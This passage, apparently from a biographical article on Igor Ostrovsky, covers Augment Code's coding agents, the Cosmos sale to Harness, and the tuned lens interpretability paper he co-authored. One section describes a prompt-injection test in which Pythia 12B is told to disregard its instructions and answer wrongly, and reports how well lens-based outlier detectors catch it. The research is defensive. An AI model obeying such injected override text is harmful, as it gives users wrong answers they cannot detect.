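The most detailed customer story is about Pure Storage, which had previously employed Ostrovsky, Dietzen and others at Augment Code. Pure Storage used the product on a codebase with 2.1 million lines of C++. According to Augment Code, Pure Storage's engineers accepted more than 130,000 completions and 77 percent of the suggestions made in chat, and new engineers became productive in weeks instead of months. The story does not compare similar teams with and without the tool. The number of accepted completions is also a weak measure of time saved, since a developer can accept a suggestion and then rewrite it.

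Another customer, the payments company Keeta, claimed a productivity gain of more than 40 percent. SiliconANGLE pointed out that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had invested in both companies.

After autocomplete and chat, Augment Code released an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as editing files and running tests. VentureBeat's *Augment Code debuts AI agent with 70% win rate over GitHub Copilot* also reported a record score on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real problems from public software projects. These results are relevant to code quality, but they don't measure how much a company gains on a large private codebase, which the founders had set out to improve.

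In 2024, SiliconANGLE cited less favorable independent findings about AI coding tools in general. The analysis firm GitClear found that these tools were adding more poor-quality code to software projects. In 2023, the market research firm Gartner had called their benefits incremental. Both assessments predate Augment Code's agent and are weak evidence about it.

### Cosmos and the sale to Harness

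Gur-Ari told SiliconANGLE (2025) that by June 2025 he had not written a line of code himself for months. He gave the work to agents, sometimes several at once, and checked their main decisions. But Vinay Perneti, Augment Code's vice president of engineering, said in *Augment Code launches Cosmos to bring agentic AI software development to teams* (Dotson, 2026) that the engineering leaders he spoke to were pushing their staff to adopt agents but were dissatisfied with their teams' output. Some developers became much faster, but colleagues could not use what one person's agent had learned.

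In response, the company launched Cosmos in June 2026. It coordinates agents across a whole team and lets them share knowledge. A developer describes the goal and the main requirements in a specification. A validator agent can compare this with the codebase and the company's usual practices, then ask the developer about anything unclear. Other agents then do most of the work. Anthropic's *Agent platform for software development* lists agents for sorting incoming tasks, writing code, testing and review, all of which use its Claude models.

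People still set priorities, check that the specification reflects what they want and make high-risk decisions. Perneti's reason was that agents were "still not good at making good long-term decisions". An error in the specification is especially harmful in such a system because every agent working from the specification can repeat it.

The company had changed chief executives by then. Matt McClernan held the position in April 2026, when WorkOS interviewed him for *Augment Code CEO Matt McClernan on the shift from copilots*. The sale followed in October, four months after the launch of Cosmos. Dotson reported that the "select Augment Code assets" in Harness's announcement included Cosmos, the command-line tool Auggie and the Code Context Engine. Harness already sold agents that test, release and monitor software. It planned to use Cosmos for the earlier steps, from an idea to finished code,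 and to let both groups of agents share information. Customers could keep their existing coding tools.

Cosmos has continued under its new owner. On 17 November, Harness (2026) announced a billing link with Anthropic for what it now calls the Harness Cosmos Software Factory Agent. Ostrovsky's position since the sale is unclear. His title in the October coverage, co-founder and chief technology officer, refers to Augment Code.

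### His statements on AI

Ostrovsky's comments in the company's announcements are brief. In April 2024 he described software engineering as "rapidly evolving into a collaboration between human and artificial intelligence". He declined to tell TechCrunch that month what the product was like to use, and about its models he said only that the company had fine-tuned "industry-leading" open ones, according to SiliconANGLE. When Harness bought the assets, he told Dotson that Augment Code had set out to bring AI to all of software development, beginning with coding, and that joining Harness was the next step. He doesn't discuss AI risk, the oversight of coding agents or governance in any of these statements.

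## The tuned lens and his part in it

In March 2023, while Augment Code was still working in secret, Ostrovsky co-authored a research paper from outside the company. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman et al., 2023) introduced a way to find out what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculations. It lists Ostrovsky under EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models.

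### How a language model builds a prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. In Pythia 6.9B, an EleutherAI model with 32 layers, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

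A layer calculates an update from the hidden states of a token and the tokens before it, then adds the update to what is already there:

new *h* = *h* + *F*(*h*)

After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state, adjusting its numbers to a standard scale. It then multiplies the result by a matrix called the unembedding to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

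Since layers add to the hidden state rather than replacing it, a transformer could form a rough prediction early and improve it layer by layer. Belrose and colleagues found two signs of this in Pythia 6.9B. Removing any single layer except the first barely worsened the predictions. They also compared each layer's updates with the direction that would reduce the model's error fastest. At every layer, at least 95 percent of the updates pointed at least partly in that direction. The alignment was weak, but much stronger than chance would produce.

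### The logit lens and its faults

If an early hidden state already contains a rough prediction, the simplest way to see it is to skip the remaining layers and apply the unembedding. A writer known as nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020 and called it the logit lens, after "logit", the technical term for the scores. In GPT-2, its predictions moved fairly steadily toward the final answer from layer to layer.

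Other models gave much poorer results. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens did not work on the GPT-Neo models and tried to fix this by keeping the model's last layer. Even with this change, Belrose and colleagues got no meaningful predictions before layer 21 when they gave GPT-Neo-2.7B a passage from a scientific abstract. With BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the current input token rather than a plausible next token.

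The logit lens is also biased, meaning it favors some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, the researchers averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output. Without bias, the two sets of averages would match. They measured the difference as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If a token's average probability is *p* in the final output and *q* in the lens, the divergence in bits is the sum of *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*) over all tokens.

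The bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although Pythia 12B is 75 times as large.

These faults have two likely causes. First, skipping the remaining layers amounts to assuming that they would add nothing, but they may add roughly the same amount to every hidden state, and the unembedding may depend on that addition. Second, layers can represent the same information differently. A few of the numbers in a hidden state also vary far more than the rest, but only in some layers.

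### A correction for each layer

The tuned lens corrects the hidden state before applying the logit lens:

TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*Ah* + *b*)

Here *A* is a square matrix that can rotate, stretch or rearrange the hidden state, and *b* is a list of constants that represents what the skipped layers add on average. Each layer has its own *A* and *b*, together called a translator in the paper. The language model does not change.

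For example, suppose the vocabulary contains only "Paris" and "Rome" and there is no normalization. At the end of the model, the first number in the hidden state is the score for "Paris" and the second is the score for "Rome", but a middle layer stores them in the opposite order, so the state (0, 2) in that layer favors "Paris". The logit lens treats the 2 as the score for "Rome" and gives "Rome" a probability of *e*² / (*e*⁰ + *e*²), or 88 percent.

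A matrix *A* that swaps the two numbers turns the state into (2, 0), which gives 88 percent for "Paris". If the model's final output is 90 percent "Paris", the swap reduces the KL divergence from about 2.3 bits to less than 0.01. Setting *b* to (0.2, 0) would raise the 88 percent to 90. In a real model, the same *A* and *b* apply to every hidden state at their layer, so the match is only approximate.

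Each translator starts out making no change, so it is initially identical to the logit lens. Training then adjusts *A* and *b* to reduce the average KL divergence from the model's final output. This took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million tokens in total. Training the translators for all of a model's layers took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

Another option is to train a separate unembedding for every layer, as earlier researchers had done with image classifiers. For Pythia 6.9B, this would mean training more than 200 million numbers per layer, compared with about 17 million for *A*. Belrose and colleagues found that this needed considerably more training and often gave worse predictions.

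The lens is trained to predict the model's own output, not the token that actually comes next in the text. This matters because a hidden state can contain information that the model never uses. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Rome" to a question about France. A lens trained on correct answers would be rewarded for detecting any trace of "Paris" in the hidden state, and might show knowledge that doesn't affect the model's prediction. Training on the model's output instead requires the lens to learn to predict "Rome", as the model does.

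### The 2023 tests

The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM, OPT, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest, with 20 billion parameters. For each model, they used 16.4 million tokens of text separate from the training text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a prediction leaves open. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family, and much lower bias.

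Better predictions were to be expected, since the translators are trained to match an output that is itself good at predicting text, and they do not prove that the lens relies on the same information as the model. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched the hidden states for the directions (weighted combinations of the numbers in a hidden state) that most influenced the tuned lens. They erased one direction at a time, by setting it to its average value, and measured how much the lens's output changed. Then they erased the same direction inside the model and measured the change in the model's final output.

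At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that the directions ranked in the same order of importance for the lens and the model. No direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. A second test, on Pythia 160M, checked whether such changes also shifted the two outputs toward the same tokens. The agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

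The researchers also tested whether the lens can show how difficult a question is for a model. They counted the layers before the lens's top answer stopped changing, and called this number the prediction depth. Using 143 versions of Pythia 12B that EleutherAI had saved at regular intervals during training, they also found when in training the model's answer to each question stopped changing. Questions that took longer to learn tended to need more layers. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks reported, from 0.16 to 0.66, and higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. On a task about recognizing duplicate questions, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

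Earlier work had found that when a prompt contains examples with wrong answers, a model's intermediate predictions can be more accurate than its final one. The tuned lens extended this finding to models on which the logit lens fails. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to the level of guessing by the last layer.

The application most relevant to security was detecting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a model's input to change its behavior. The researchers ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added message telling it to disregard its instructions and give a wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded how the probabilities of the possible answers changed from layer to layer. They then trained standard outlier detectors on normal prompts only, with no examples of the attack.

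On five tasks, detection scored between 0.98 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a simpler method did about as well by measuring only how unusual the hidden state in the model's middle layer is.

| Task | Tuned lens, better of two detectors | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| The five best tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 1.00 |
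| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens was ahead only on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The test also used only one form of attack, and in four of the five best tasks the attack cut the model's accuracy to below 7 percent. An injection with a subtler effect would probably be harder to find.

Editing models also gave mixed results. The researchers used each lens to find parts of a small OPT model that promote offensive words, then switched them off. Switching off 20 parts found with the tuned lens lowered the toxicity figure from 0.50 to 0.39, while switching off 20 found with the logit lens lowered it to 0.43. In four other models, the edits made no significant difference.

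### Later use and criticism

Researchers have since applied the tuned lens to other kinds of models and questions. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) extended it to recurrent language models, which process text in order and carry information forward in a fixed-size memory. *LLM Microscope* (2025) used both lenses to study whether a model's answer is correct and whether the model uses information in the prompt.

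*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) illustrates what the correction can add by tracing how a model gets from "the best of times" to "worst". With the logit lens, the responsible parts of the model are readable only in layers 9 to 11, and earlier layers look like noise. With the tuned lens, a unit in layer 3 already favors "worst", and one in layer 5 translates to "opposite".

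These early readings need some caution, because a translator is trained to match the model's final output and may skip the steps before it. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and computes "France" before "Paris". Training rewards the translator for predicting "Paris" as soon as the hidden state makes this possible, so "France" may never appear. Similarly, "worst" in layer 3 could partly reflect the translator's training to predict the final answer. That explanation is less likely for "opposite", which is not the model's final answer.

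The correction is a disadvantage for some purposes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared the lenses as guides to steering, which adds a list of numbers to the hidden state to push the model toward a certain output. Steering works better at some layers than at others, so the researchers tried all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B to find the best one for each of five kinds of task. The logit lens identified the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of them. The tuned lens did so only for geography. For analogies it indicated layer 21 instead of layer 24, and steering at layer 21 had 8 percent of the best layer's effect.

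The paper's explanation is that the logit lens measures exactly what steering uses. The added numbers pass through the model's remaining layers, not through a translator, so a layer that is readable only after correction is not necessarily a good place to steer. The tuned lens was still useful for diagnosis, as it removed an anomaly at the last layer of a Qwen model, where the logit lens had found almost no sign of the answers to geography questions. The researchers also trained their own lens for Pythia using a different method, and its results agreed closely with those from EleutherAI's published lens.

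Belrose and colleagues had tested their approach only on language, but thought it would probably work for other kinds of data. *LatentLens* (2026) tested it on models that convert an image into hidden states and pass these to a language model. In the best of four combinations, the tuned lens raised the share of image tokens with an understandable reading by 1.8 percentage points over the logit lens, but it did worse in the other three. With one model, it helped in the early layers but lowered the share by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31.

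*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open models can help explain closed ones, repeated part of its analysis with tuned lenses and found no sign that they changed the results significantly. The check was small, using 100 prompts and a single training run.

Anthropic introduced a newer method, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the tuned lens, it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix specific to the layer and then applies the model's unembedding. The researchers calculate this matrix directly rather than training a translator to match the model's output. They measure how a small change in the hidden state would affect the model's last layer, both at the current token and at later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts.

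The Jacobian lens therefore shows which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce at some point, even if none of them comes next. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. A method designed to match the next prediction is less likely to reveal such words. However, the Jacobian lens's readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the model, and its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

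### What Ostrovsky contributed

The clearest credit to Ostrovsky is in the documentation of the software that accompanies the paper. *Tuned Lens*, by EleutherAI and the AI safety nonprofit FAR AI, describes the library as "originally conceived by Igor Ostrovsky and Stella Biderman at EleutherAI" and built by researchers from both organizations. A copy of the project's introduction on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, links his name to the Twitter account igoro, which matches the name of his blog, so there is little doubt that this is the same person.

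The sentence refers to the library, but the library's main purpose is to train and use tuned lenses, so it is reasonable to credit Ostrovsky and Biderman with the original idea for the project. It is unknown whether that idea already included the final formula. The idea also built on the work of others, especially the logit lens and earlier research on image classifiers.

Ostrovsky's contribution is hard to judge from the author order, which varies between listings. In March 2023, Belrose and colleagues listed him fifth of eight. He is sixth in the citation suggested in the library's documentation and second, after Belrose, in a later listing of the paper. The November 2025 revision does not describe who did what, so there is no basis for crediting him with a particular experiment or with the method for finding important directions.

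The project's code repository dates from 3 October 2022, five months before the paper. Ecosyste.ms counts eight pull requests (proposed changes to the code), of which Lev McKinney submitted five and Belrose one. McKinney is also the only listed maintainer of the published package. Ostrovsky does not appear in these records, but they leave out individual commits (saved changes), so he could have written early code without submitting a pull request. The trained lenses are publicly available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where Belrose is the only contributor listed for EleutherAI's *tuned-lens*.
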